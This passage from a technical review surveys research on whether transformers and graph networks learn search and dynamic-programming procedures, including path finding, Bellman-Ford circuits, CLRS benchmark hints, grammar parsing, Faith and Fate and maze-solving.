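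The evidence for shortcuts is weaker on short chains. The rules-first model was still 96% accurate on three-step problems from the other method, which would fit a network that chains a few steps correctly and relies on statistics for the rest. Zhang and colleagues didn't look inside the network, so they couldn't tell whether it worked this way. A shortage of layers can't be the whole explanation for the reliance on statistics, because BERT had enough layers to solve every SimpleLogic problem. In the connectivity experiments of Ye and colleagues, by contrast, the shortcut grew because some training graphs needed more layers than the network had.

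### The path-star task

A network can also fail because of how it is trained. Language models usually learn by predicting each word from the correct words before it, a method called teacher forcing. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents a path-finding task designed so that this method fails.

The graph is a star, with several arms of equal length leaving a central start vertex. The goal is the end of one arm, and the network has to write out the path to it. For example, if the arms are 5→8→1→6 and 5→3→9→2 and the goal is 2, the answer is 5, 3, 9, 2. A person would trace the arm back from 2 to the centre, which requires no choices because only one edge leads into each vertex along the way.

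During training, however, the network is given the correct 3 before it has to predict 9. It only needs to find the edge that starts at 3 and copy its other end. It can get 2 from 9 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. The cheat doesn't work for the first step, where the network has to choose between 8 and 3.

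Once the network can predict the later vertices with the cheat, it no longer learns from them how to trace the arm backwards. It has to learn the whole procedure from the first step of the path alone. That is hard because a single mistake in tracing leads to an arbitrary vertex, so a procedure with four correct steps out of five scores no better than one with none. If the network had ten candidate operations for each of five steps, it would have to find the one right combination among 100,000. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that learning time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

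Their experiments support this. They trained networks on 200,000 star graphs until the networks fitted the training data perfectly, then tested them on new stars with the same number and length of arms. The networks chose the right arm about as often as random guessing would, roughly half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. The result was the same for small transformers trained from scratch, the pretrained language model GPT-2, and Mamba, a recurrent architecture. Unlike the failures on SimpleLogic, these failures occurred on the same distribution used in training.

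To confirm the cheat, the researchers placed the networks on a randomly chosen arm. The networks almost always followed it to the end, whether or not the goal was there. Training them to write the path backwards, from goal to start, let even the small networks solve the task. Hiding the correct earlier vertices during training also worked, but only on some of the easier graphs. There, the networks learned the vertices nearest the goal first, as they would if they traced the arm backwards.

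*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) points out that this small example is important because Bachmann and Nagarajan present it as evidence that next-token prediction cannot learn every task. Experiments on other graphs suggest a narrower conclusion.

### Training data that rule out shortcuts

In the most thorough study of path finding in transformers, *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov, Pawar and colleagues gave small transformers a directed graph without cycles, a start vertex and a goal vertex, and asked only for the next vertex on a path to the goal. If there were several such paths, the next vertex on any of them counted as correct.

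They measured the difficulty of a problem by how far a solver must look to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. If P is the path from start to goal, and the Sᵢ are paths from the start that share no other vertex with P, this look-ahead distance is

L = min(|P|, max |Sᵢ|)

where the bars stand for length in edges. In the seven-vertex graph with edges A→B, A→C, B→D, B→E, C→F and D→G, the path from A to G has three edges, and the only separate path, A→C→F, has two. The look-ahead distance is therefore 2. After two steps the branch through C has ended without reaching G, which leaves only B. The measure describes the problem, and a network could still get the right answer without looking ahead at all.

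Saparov and colleagues compared three sources of training graphs:

- The naive distribution gives each vertex between one and four random parents. Most of its problems have a look-ahead distance of only 1 or 2, and distances above 6 almost never occur.
- The star distribution uses path-star graphs, with varying numbers and lengths of arms.
- The balanced distribution builds each graph around a chosen look-ahead distance, so that all distances are equally common. It starts with a chain from start to goal and adds other branches at least as long. In such a graph the start would be the only vertex with no incoming edge, which a network could exploit. The generator therefore adds a chain leading into the start, and further vertices with several random connections.

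For each distribution, the researchers trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on 883 million freshly generated examples, with up to 41 vertices per graph. The network trained on naive graphs was inaccurate even at a distance of 5. The one trained on balanced graphs, with distances up to 20, was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph. Another network, trained on balanced graphs with distances up to 12, also solved problems at distances of 13 and 14 but none beyond that. The pattern was similar when the researchers replaced edges with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", which turns path finding into proof search.

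The network trained on stars did reasonably well on balanced graphs, though less well on naive ones. This is surprising given Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument, because the network only ever had to predict the difficult first step. It probably succeeded because the stars' arms varied in length. Short arms take only a step or two to trace, so the network could learn the procedure gradually. It also saw thousands of times as many examples as theirs did. The first step therefore seems to be unlearnable only under certain conditions, such as when every arm is long.

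### Path-merging

To find out how the balanced network solved these problems, Saparov and colleagues looked for an algorithm they call path-merging. For each vertex, the algorithm stores a set of vertices reachable from it. At each layer, it expands all of these sets at once, merging each with the set of a vertex at its edge.

In the chain 1→2→3→4→5→6→7→8, once the network has read the edges, each vertex has a set containing itself and its successor. In the first merge, vertex 1 adds vertex 2's set to its own and reaches vertex 3, while vertex 3's set grows to reach vertex 5. In the second merge, vertex 1 adds vertex 3's set and reaches vertex 5. In the third, it adds vertex 5's set, which by then reaches the end of the chain. The last column shows how far a breadth-first search from vertex 1 would get in the same number of rounds.

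| | Set of vertex 1 | Set of vertex 3 | Set of vertex 5 | Breadth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges read | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 1–2 |
| First merge | 1–3 | 3–5 | 5–7 | 1–3 |
| Second merge | 1–5 | 3–7 | 5–8 | 1–4 |
| Third merge | 1–8 | 3–8 | 5–8 | 1–5 |

Breadth-first search moves a single frontier one edge per round, so it would need three more rounds to reach vertex 8. Graph neural networks, which pass information along edges, also advance one edge per layer. Path-merging can double its range with each layer because the sets for distant vertices have been growing in parallel. Some transformers that track rearrangements of objects similarly combine steps in pairs, then fours. These sets record which vertices are reachable but not how far away they are, so path-merging finds a first step that leads to the goal but, unlike breadth-first search, may not find a shortest path.

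Saparov and colleagues identified the algorithm one input at a time. Working backward from the last layer, they changed each attention weight, which controls how much one position copies from another, and noted which changes lowered the score of the network's answer. For each important copying operation, they replaced vertex labels in the input or blanked out positions to see what information the operation depended on. This gave them a map of how information moved through the network. They counted an input as explained if every vertex on the path reached the final position through an unbroken series of merges starting from the input.

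Saparov and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 inputs. Path-merging explained almost all of them in the trained networks, but the method did not find it in an untrained network with random weights. This control matters because a method that rebuilds an algorithm from hundreds of small effects might find one in any network. But the control is fairly easy to pass, because an untrained network has no other way of finding paths that could be mistaken for path-merging. The analysis also discards operations that don't fit the hypothesis. The researchers accept that the networks may use other algorithms or heuristics alongside path-merging on some inputs.

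The maps also suggest why the network trained on distances up to 12 failed beyond 14. Four full doublings would cover 16 steps, and the network had six layers, but many of its merges used smaller sets than were available. It had more layers than its training problems needed, so training did not require each merge to be as large as possible. Ye and colleagues saw something similar in their simplified transformer. A single layer can cover three steps, but when they trained it only on graphs with distances up to two, it failed on longer chains. They got the best results when the longest distances in the training graphs matched the network's limit.

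Saparov and colleagues call path-merging a form of search, which is normal usage in computer science. But like the matrix powers that Ye and colleagues found, it falls short of the kind of search that defines a mesa-optimizer. In its ideal form, the algorithm computes the set of vertices that each vertex can reach, and uses the goal only at the end, to pick a neighbour whose set contains it. That last step compares options, but only by looking up whether each neighbour can reach the goal, which the network has already computed.

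### Larger graphs and larger networks

For each maximum graph size, Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer networks on 236 million examples, varying only the random starting weights. As the maximum size increased, the share of networks that learned the task fell close to zero.

On graphs of up to 31 vertices, larger networks reached an early plateau faster, but their size had no clear relation to how much training they needed to get past it and solve the task. The same was true of a variant closer to current language models. The researchers concluded that increasing scale alone would not produce robust search, although they said much larger models might behave differently.

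In other experiments, the networks could write out intermediate steps. One task was to continue a depth-first search, which follows a branch to its end and then backs up to try another. On the seven-vertex graph, a written search might read A, B, E, B, D, G, with a return to B after the dead end at E. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size tested, but learning again became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation overall. A second format, which alternated between choosing a visited vertex and choosing one of its unvisited children, gave similar results.

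### Backward chaining in trees

Finding a path is easier in a tree than in a general graph, because each node has only one parent, so the route from the goal back to the root involves no choices. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer on 150,000 binary trees with 16 nodes each. The model was given a tree's edges in random order, its root, and one leaf as the goal, and had to write the path from the root to that leaf. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

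The network works backwards from the goal, a method Brinkmann and colleagues call backward chaining. Its first layer labels each node with its parent and copies the goal to the position where the network will write its next answer. Each of the five remaining layers looks up the parent of the last node found and adds it to the list, so the network can climb five edges. If the current node is at most five edges above the goal, the climb identifies the child to step to next.

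They tested the explanation with causal scrubbing, a stricter form of activation patching. If the explanation is right, the only relevant information in the third layer's attention output is which node is two edges above the goal. They therefore replaced that output with the layer's attention output on a different tree that had the same node two edges above the goal, and made equivalent replacements in the other layers. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance.

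Longer paths need more than one climb. The main climb starts at the goal, while others start from other nodes and store their results at positions the network doesn't need for anything else, such as commas. If one climb has found that the goal lies below B, and another that B lies below A, the network can join them. A probe could read these partial paths from the activations fairly reliably. When the researchers overwrote those activations with ones from another tree, performance didn't change on paths of up to four edges and barely changed at five, but it dropped on longer paths. The network therefore uses the stored paths, and only when one climb isn't enough, as expected.

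Joining partial paths resembles path-merging, but each climb moves one edge per layer and climbs start from only a few places, whereas the networks of Saparov and colleagues merged sets at every vertex. The difference probably comes from the task, since a vertex in a general graph can have several parents and a single upward climb would miss some routes.

As a fallback, the tree network's last two layers also raise the scores of the current node's children unless they are leaves. This is a heuristic, since a child with children of its own may still not lead to the goal. The heuristic works quite well on long paths, because a 16-node tree with a long path has few side branches. So the same network runs a general algorithm within a limited range and relies on a heuristic beyond it. The 99.7% accuracy figure doesn't show this division, and neither would an experiment that used only short paths.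 The detailed analysis covered only inputs that list the edges from the leaves upwards, though preliminary checks suggested similar mechanisms for other orders.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained their network by next-token prediction on complete paths, the same method that failed on path-star graphs. It probably worked on trees because their paths contain forks after the first step. At each fork, the network has to use the goal again instead of just copying the next edge. Forks near the goal need only one or two steps of climbing, so the network can learn from them the procedure that the first step needs in full. If so, next-token prediction fails on path-star graphs because the only choice comes at the start, and the failure doesn't show that the method can never teach a network to plan.

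### Proofs that transformers can learn depth-first search

Several recent papers prove that a transformer can learn a search procedure through gradient-based training when it writes out its steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) does this for trees. It uses the same task as Brinkmann and colleagues but with a one-layer transformer, which writes the path from goal to root and then reverses it. The longer written answer makes up for having fewer layers. But a tree has only one path between any two nodes, so the task involves little search.

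Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, extend the result to directed graphs with cycles and dead ends, and prove all their theorems in Lean. Their network has two layers. The first copies information from the previous position, so that each edge and each move in the written search appears as a pair. The second has two attention heads. One gives points to the current vertex's children and cancels the points of children already in the written search. The other gives fewer points to the vertex from which the search first reached the current one.

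On the seven-vertex graph, the search visits A, B and then E. E has no children, so only B gets points and the search backs up to it. At B, the points for E cancel out because the search has already been there. D gets a larger score as an unvisited child than A gets as the way back, so the search moves to D. The network doesn't need a separate rule for when to back up, because the score for going back is highest only when no unvisited child is left.

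The learning theorem says that training drives the network's error towards zero on every directed graph of a given size, even though all its training examples come from one graph with the labels shuffled. It assumes a good deal:

- The researchers fix the first layer in advance, along with the parts of the second layer that determine what each head writes. Training adjusts only where the two heads look.
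- The training graph is a hub with several children and a short chain leading into it, and the network trains on the search around that hub. Every relabelling of the graph is equally common.
- The starting weights are small and follow a chosen pattern. From a completely uniform start, the head for backing up may never become active.
- The theorem compares graphs with the same number of vertices, so it doesn't promise that a network trained on small graphs will work on larger ones.

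A simulation with 16 vertices matched the predicted rates of learning. On 300 random graphs, the trained network eventually chose a valid move in every state tested, though it took about 500 times as long to learn the hardest states as the rest.

Ma and Sojoudi also show by construction what more layers could add. A network with k layers can check, before each move, whether an unvisited child leads to the goal within a certain range, for a total look-ahead of

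L = 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³

steps. Six layers give 9 steps and ten layers give 129. Each extra layer doubles the radius covered, much as in path-merging. However, these weights are set by hand, and the learning theorem covers only the two-layer network. The check also doesn't guarantee a shortest path or a faster search in the worst case.

In both of these papers, the network learns from examples of correct searches. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) study a network that learns without them. The network explores a hidden tree in which every node has either k children or none. Its only inputs are its current position and whether it has hit a dead end, and it gets a reward only for reaching the goal. They prove that training on trees one level deep, and then two levels deep, produces a depth-first search that also works on deeper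 trees. After training on one-level trees alone, the network backs out of dead ends but not out of nodes whose children it has all tried, and its success rate on a tree of depth l is at most on the order of 1/kˡ⁻¹.

The proof assumes a simplified model with two attention heads, mutually perpendicular codes for the symbols, and the staged training schedule. The environment also limits which strategies can work, because an attempt fails if the network repeats a move it has already made from the same node. A network that leaves a node too early can therefore never go back for the children it missed, so depth-first search is the only strategy that always succeeds. The theorem shows that training can find this strategy from reward alone, but it doesn't show that training would still produce it if other strategies also worked.

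These theorems don't contradict the experiments of Saparov and colleagues, who trained ordinary networks from random starting weights on varied graphs and measured how the difficulty grows with graph size. The theorems apply to networks that are simplified or partly fixed and to carefully chosen training problems, and they don't show that learning stays easy as graphs grow. Together, the theorems and experiments suggest that transformers are limited on written search mostly by how training proceeds, because suitable weights exist even in very small networks. The experiments behind the pessimism about scale also used small networks trained on one task, so they are weak evidence about large language models.

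For mesa-optimization, written search is different from path-merging. A transformer running a depth-first search tries alternatives and abandons those that fail, but it does so across many forward passes and in text that anyone can read. Within a single pass, the network of Ma and Sojoudi only compares a few scores for the next move. The closest thing to a learned preference is in an extension by Yang and colleagues, where the goal is more likely to lie in some branches than in others and later rewards count for less. The best strategy is then to try the likelier branches first, and their trained networks did so. This order reflects how often each branch led to the goal in training, and the network doesn't evaluate the branches of the particular tree it is searching.

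In *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the searcher explores a hidden tree and receives a noisy estimate of the value of each node it visits, which it can use to decide where to go next. Kim and colleagues prove that transformers can carry out several search strategies of this type, including a variant of the tree search used in game-playing programs. The proof uses an idealized transformer whose attention picks out positions exactly and whose other layers can compute any function of a single position. Small transformers trained from scratch learned to imitate the strategies and generalized somewhat to deeper trees than those in training. Qwen3-8B, a small language model from 2025, initially did no better than a program that picks unexplored nodes at random, and did worse when it wrote out its reasoning first. Fine-tuning on examples of search brought it closer to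 the specialized algorithms.

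## Dynamic programming in graph networks and grammar models

Path-merging builds long connections from shorter ones the network has already stored. Dynamic programming uses the same idea. It divides a problem into smaller ones, solves each once, keeps the answers in a table and combines them by a fixed rule called a recurrence. This saves work when several larger problems share a smaller one. Dynamic programming also suits research on what networks learn, because the recurrence specifies which intermediate values to look for and how each should depend on the others.

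### Bellman-Ford and message passing

The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds shortest routes in a graph whose edges have lengths, called weights. It keeps an estimate d(v) of the distance from the start to each vertex v. The estimate is 0 for the start and infinite for every other vertex. In each round, every vertex then updates its estimate:

dₖ₊₁(v) = min over u of [dₖ(u) + w(u, v)]

Here u is any neighbour with an edge to v, and w(u, v) is the weight of that edge. Each vertex also counts as its own neighbour at distance 0, so its estimate never gets worse.

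Suppose a graph has four vertices and five edges: S→A with weight 4, S→B with weight 1, B→A with weight 2, A→C with weight 1 and B→C with weight 5. Starting from S, the estimates are:

| | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Round 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ |
| Round 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Round 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In round 2, A's estimate falls from 4 to 3 because the route through B (1 + 2 = 3) is shorter than the direct edge. C's estimate in that round is 5 because it is still based on A's old estimate of 4, and it falls to 4 in round 3. After k rounds, each estimate is the length of the shortest route with at most k edges.

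A graph neural network has almost the same structure. It stores a list of numbers for each vertex. In each round, a small network computes a message for every edge from the numbers at its two ends, and each vertex updates its numbers using the sum, maximum or minimum of its incoming messages. If each vertex u stores d(u), the message from u to v is d(u) + w(u, v), and v takes the smallest message it receives, then one round of message passing is one round of Bellman-Ford. The loops over vertices and rounds are built into the design, so the small network only has to learn the addition.

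Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, called this kind of match algorithmic alignment and gave it a numerical measure. Suppose a network has n modules and would carry out the algorithm exactly if each module i computed a function fᵢ. The measure is

M = n · maxᵢ C(fᵢ)

where C(fᵢ) is the number of examples a module needs to learn fᵢ to a given accuracy. A small M means good alignment. They prove that about M examples are enough to learn the whole task, but the proof assumes that the modules train one at a time with the correct intermediate answers.

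Xu and colleagues trained their networks in the ordinary way, on final answers, and the results followed the same pattern. One task was to find the difference in value between the most and least valuable of several treasures. A plain fully connected network scored 9% on new examples. When the researchers sorted the treasures by value first, it scored 100%, because it then had only a subtraction to learn. On a shortest-path game, only graph networks with at least four rounds did well, reaching 94% with four rounds and 95% with seven. Standard Bellman-Ford would have needed seven. Xu and colleagues suggest that the four-round network matches a faster version of the algorithm, though accuracy alone can't confirm that it learned one. *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (Dudzik and Veličković, 2022) later extended the formal link between graph networks and dynamic programming well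 beyond Bellman-Ford.

### A ten-connection circuit and a shortcut

Good alignment makes an algorithm easier to learn but doesn't guarantee that training finds it. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked for Bellman-Ford inside trained graph networks. Its tool searches for a circuit, a small set of connections between neurons that is enough to produce the network's behaviour.

The tool starts by pairing each graph with a corrupted copy that has the same vertices and edges. For shortest paths, every edge weight in the copy is zero, and the starting values of the source and the other vertices are swapped. Patching every connection separately would take one run per connection, so the tool estimates the effects instead. It multiplies the change in the sending neuron's activation between the two graphs by the sensitivity of the output to the receiving neuron, then averages over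 vertices and graphs. A slower version also averages the sensitivity over several steps between the corrupted and the original input. The tool then takes the highest-scoring connections in turn and adds the highest-scoring complete path from input to output that includes each one, so the resulting circuit is always connected and can run by itself.

The first network had two message-passing rounds and took the smallest incoming message at each vertex. It trained on a few graphs with at most six vertices, under a penalty that pushed unneeded weights towards zero, and then worked on test graphs with up to 200 vertices. The tool found a circuit of 10 connections out of 18,240, which matches the smallest circuit that Nerem and colleagues had predicted in earlier theoretical work. The circuit alone had a slightly lower error than the whole network. Removing it from the network raised the error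 from about 0.06 to more than 20,000.

The network handled the large test graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, when its circuit still had 73 connections. The circuit shrank to 31 connections after 2,000 passes and 10 after 3,000. The lost connections were part of the working algorithm, unlike the memorized table that weight decay removed in the modular addition network.

This circuit comes closer to search than the Clock or path-merging does. Each vertex compares candidate routes through its neighbours, scores them by length and keeps the best score. But the designers supplied most of that comparison when they made each vertex take the smallest message. In another version, vertices did not count as their own neighbours, so the network itself had to learn to compare a vertex's old estimate b with the best new one, a. It learned to compute

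min(a, b) = a − max(a − b, 0)

which takes only a few of its simple units. Training can therefore produce a comparison between two scored options, at least when the design already provides the options and the loop. Xu and colleagues went further in building search into a network. Their task was to decide whether any subset of a list of numbers adds up to zero, and they designed a network that goes through every subset. It reached 98% accuracy, but training only had to teach it to check one subset. A network like this does search, though it is weak evidence that gradient descent finds search on its own.

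He and colleagues next trained a network on two tasks at once. It had to give each vertex's distance from the start and also decide whether the start could reach the vertex at all, which is normally a job for breadth-first search. On the test graphs it answered the second question perfectly. Yet its circuit had only 11 connections and was almost identical to the Bellman-Ford circuit. The score for "reachable" was

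2.6463 − 0.2927x

where x is the network's internal value for the distance. The score is positive when x is below about 9. Vertices that the start cannot reach keep a very large initial distance, so they land far on the other side of the threshold. The network never ran a separate breadth-first search.

The rule is correct as long as all real distances stay below the threshold, which they did in a test set of hundreds of graphs much larger than those in training. It should fail if all the edge weights are multiplied by a large enough number, because that increases the distances without changing which vertices are reachable from the start. A tester who had not read the network's weights would have had little reason to try this.

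### Training on intermediate steps

Another way to get a network to learn a particular algorithm is to train it on the steps as well as the answers. Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022), in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, did this for 30 algorithms from a standard computer science textbook (CLRS stands for its four authors). Every example includes the input, the output and a series of hints, which record the state of the algorithm as it runs. For insertion sort on the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, the hints follow this sequence:

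5, 2, 4, 3, 1 → 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 → 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 → 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 → 1, 2, 3, 4, 5

Each step moves the next number into its place among those already sorted. An encoder converts the input and current hints into numbers at each vertex, one or more rounds of message passing update them, and a decoder predicts the next hints. The network then repeats the process with the same weights. During training it gets the correct hints half the time and its own predictions otherwise, while in testing it gets only its own predictions. The training objective penalizes errors in both the hints and the final output.

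A network that learned the right update should be able to repeat it on larger inputs, but most networks tested in 2022 did not. They were trained on inputs with 16 elements, and at that size a standard message-passing network scored above 90% on most algorithms. On inputs with 64 elements, its average fell to 45%, and it scored 12% on sorting. The best design averaged 51% at the larger size.

Later results vary greatly by algorithm. He and colleagues trained one network on seven graph algorithms, using graphs of up to 16 vertices, and tested it on graphs of 80. It scored 98% on breadth-first search and 83% on Bellman-Ford, but only 36% on depth-first search. Its circuits for related algorithms shared many connections, which may help explain why training on similar tasks together can improve performance on each.

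It is also unclear how much the hints help. *SALSA-CLRS* (2023), a version of the benchmark with larger and sparser graphs, reports that networks can do without hints and may even benefit from their absence. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023) develops training methods that use only inputs and outputs.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, found that a network can largely ignore its hints. They trained the benchmark's standard network on insertion sort with lists of 16 numbers. Its errors fell quickly on the final output but hardly at all on the hints. The researchers then applied the output decoder, normally used only at the end, to the activations after every step. Of 64 lists, 32 decoded to the correct order at step 4, and 52 did by step 10. Real insertion sort didn't finish any of them before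 step 14.

The network had therefore worked out most of the answers without following insertion sort. The researchers call this a shortcut but did not identify the procedure it used. It may be a parallel shortcut rather than a statistical one, because every element can exchange messages with every other and could find its final position by counting how many numbers are smaller. This method would be correct for any list the network could count accurately. The evidence on hints is also limited, since the reported training curves cover 1,000 steps, whereas Veličković and colleagues trained for 10,000.

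To prevent the shortcut, Mylonas and Spyropoulos built a new model around the steps of insertion sort. Elements sit in a chain and can exchange values only with their immediate neighbours, so the model cannot sort a list in a few steps. Each element also has one of six labels, such as "the number now being inserted". After every step the model must convert its activations back into these labels, which stops it from carrying other information forward. The model gets the result of each comparison between neighbours as an input, so it doesn't have to learn to compare numbers. After training on lists of 16, it sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers correctly.

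The model also needed one more training signal. The researchers trained an extra node, which collects information from the whole chain, to recognize when the current number had reached its place. Without that signal, the model sorted no lists correctly, even at the training length. The perfect scores therefore show that a network can run insertion sort reliably when its designers provide most of the algorithm, but not that ordinary training would find it.

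### Parsing with a table

Language offers a harder case of dynamic programming, because the network's designers do not build in the recurrence. A context-free grammar is a set of rules for replacing a symbol with a sequence of other symbols until only words, or other basic symbols, are left. Parsing means working out which rules could have produced a given string. The standard method fills in a table whose entry T(i, j, a) is true if the symbol a can produce everything from position i + 1 to position j. For a rule a → b c, the recurrence is:

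T(i, j, a) is true if T(i, k, b) and T(k, j, c) are both true for some k between i and j

One example is a grammar with the rule R → P Q, in which P can produce 12 or 121 and Q can produce 12 or 22. To parse 12122, the method first finds that P can cover the first two symbols or the first three. If P covers two, Q would have to produce 122, which it can't. If P covers three, Q can produce the remaining 22, so T(0, 5, R) is true. The table also records that Q can produce the third and fourth symbols, 12, even though the final parse doesn't use that entry. A parser can't discard such entries early, because it may not be clear until much later which ones the parse needs.

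In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 to predict the next symbol in strings from artificial grammars. The strings were hundreds of symbols long, and the hardest grammars used only three basic symbols, so short stretches were highly ambiguous. The training data didn't include the grammars or any parses, but the transformers learned to produce strings that almost always obeyed the rules.

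The researchers then trained linear probes to read which higher-level symbol each position belonged to. On the hardest grammar, the probes were 93–100% accurate for a transformer with a modern method of encoding position, depending on the level of the grammar, and 45–71% accurate for an untrained network. Information about a completed part of the string was also available at or next to the position where that part ended, which is a convenient place to store the table entry.

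To combine two entries, the network would need to attend from the end of one part to the end of the part before it. Allen-Zhu and Li measured attention between positions and subtracted the average for each distance to remove any general preference for nearby positions. The remaining attention was strongest between the ends of adjacent parts, as the recurrence requires. They conclude that the networks largely imitate dynamic programming, but consider it nearly impossible to identify the exact version because the calculations can be ordered in so many ways.

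They also trained a transformer whose attention was fixed in advance, so it took the same averages over earlier positions regardless of the string's content. It couldn't attend selectively to the ends of parts, but the probes were just as accurate on it. It also learned the grammars fairly well, although not as well as the best networks with ordinary attention. Finding the table entries in a network therefore doesn't show that it computes them through the attention pattern that resembles the recurrence.

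The probes also tested only the entries that belong to the final parse. In the example above, they would look for P over the first three symbols and Q over the last two, but not for the unused Q in the middle. A network that reached the correct parse without a table could pass this test. Stronger evidence would come from finding the unused entries too, then changing one entry and checking that the entries built from it change as the recurrence predicts.

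Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, studied networks that fill in hidden words, using a version of the table that contains probabilities. The inside probability α(A, i, j) is the chance that symbol A produces words i to j:

α(A, i, j) = Σ Pr[A → B C] · α(B, i, k) · α(C, k + 1, j)

The sum runs over all pairs of symbols B and C and all split points k. A second recurrence gives the outside probability, which accounts for the rest of the sentence around those words. Multiplying the inside and outside probabilities shows how likely it is that A covers those words in the whole sentence.

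Zhao and colleagues proved that this method, the inside-outside algorithm, gives the best possible predictions of hidden words when a grammar of this type generates the text. They also showed that a transformer could run it. Their exact construction would need about 1,600 attention heads per layer for an English grammar, while BERT has 12. An approximate version needed 15 heads per layer and still recovered much of the sentence structure.

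They then trained networks on artificial text from a grammar fitted to English. This removed word meaning, which might have helped a probe guess the structure. A small neural probe's predictions correlated with the algorithm's probabilities at 0.93 for two-word stretches and 0.77 for ten-word stretches. The correlations for a linear probe were 0.88 and 0.51, so at least for longer stretches, a linear probe cannot accurately recover the probabilities from the network.

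The more powerful probe may also have learned part of the task itself, as a control task on sentence structure suggests. On the last layer, the linear probe scored 80% on the real task and 61% on random labels attached to words. The neural probe scored 78% and 69%, a much smaller gap. The proof doesn't settle the matter either, because any method that assigns the same probabilities to the hidden words does equally well in training, just as the Clock and the Pizza both add correctly.

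### Faith and Fate

The best-known case against the idea that language models learn such procedures is from Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*. One of their tasks is a small dynamic programming problem: choose numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible and no two of them are next to each other. If xᵢ is the i-th number and best(i) is the largest sum possible using the first i numbers, then

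best(i) = max(best(i − 1), best(i − 2) + xᵢ)

where best(0) and best(−1) are 0. The first option leaves xᵢ out and the second includes it. For the list 3, 5, 4, 1, 2, the values are 3, 5, 7, 7 and 9. Working backwards from 9 shows that the best choice is 3, 4 and 2. A simple heuristic, taking the largest available number each time, would choose 5 and then 2, for a total of only 7.

Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on this problem, on multiplication and on logic puzzles. Without special training, ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%, but accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger problems. They then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications and 142,000 lists of up to five numbers. It became almost perfect at the sizes it had practised, but much less accurate on larger ones. The same thing happened when they trained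 it to write out the steps, and when they continued the multiplication training long after it had stopped improving, in case it learned the general rule late, as networks do in modular addition.

The researchers' explanation is that the models match familiar pieces of a calculation. The researchers draw each problem as a graph, with intermediate values as vertices and operations as edges. A model that has often seen a piece of this graph in training can reproduce that piece's result. It can solve a new problem if enough of the pieces are familiar, but it has not learned a rule for combining arbitrary pieces.

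They support this partly by examining which digits the models got right in wrong answers. For each output digit Y and group of input digits X, they calculated

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

where H measures uncertainty. The result is 1 if X determines Y completely and 0 if X reveals nothing about it. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. The first digits are also informative. For example, any number in the thirties times any number in the forties is between 1,200 and 1,911, so the answer starts with 1. As this measure predicts, the models often got the digits at both ends right when the rest of the answer was wrong.

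The rule for last digits holds for every multiplication and is part of the ordinary procedure, so using it isn't a statistical shortcut. We would also expect a model that had learned the recurrence to succeed on familiar pieces, because dynamic programming solves large problems by repeating the same small steps. The failure on larger problems is stronger evidence, but it has other possible causes. One, which Dziri and colleagues point out, is that errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time, even if it is following the correct procedure. Accumulated errors alone would cause a gradual decline, however, and Dziri and colleagues found a sharp drop outside the training sizes.

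The failure may also come from trouble with positions. Zhou and colleagues got small transformers to add longer numbers by using position labels and a different written format, so the failure of one format doesn't show that writing out steps can't help in general.

The models in *Faith and Fate* are also long out of date. Its suggestion that transformers may be inherently limited on problems with many dependent steps looks much weaker now that an unreleased OpenAI model has produced the research proofs in the OpenAI Math Collection. These proofs do not show how a model multiplies, however, and recent studies suggest that small transformers still learn multiplication in an unusual order. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports that transformers learn the digits of a product partly independently of one another. In *Shattered Compositionality*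 (2026), transformers trained to multiply a 50-digit number by a single digit learned the answer from both ends at once, while the school method works from right to left so that each carry is available for the next digit.

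## Mazes: longer iteration, written search traces and misplaced goals

A maze is a graph drawn on a grid, with open cells as vertices and passages as edges. An experimenter can enlarge it, add loops or move its goal without changing anything else. A network that runs a general maze-solving procedure should keep working after each change. If a network fails, the pattern of failures helps identify the method it learned.

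### Running a network for longer

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) took networks that repeat one block of layers and ran them for longer on larger mazes. This had modest success, in that a network trained on 9 × 9 mazes could solve 13 × 13 ones. (These sizes count pixels in a picture of the maze, including walls, so a 9 × 9 maze has only 5 × 5 cells.) But if such a network ran for too long, its answers got worse again.

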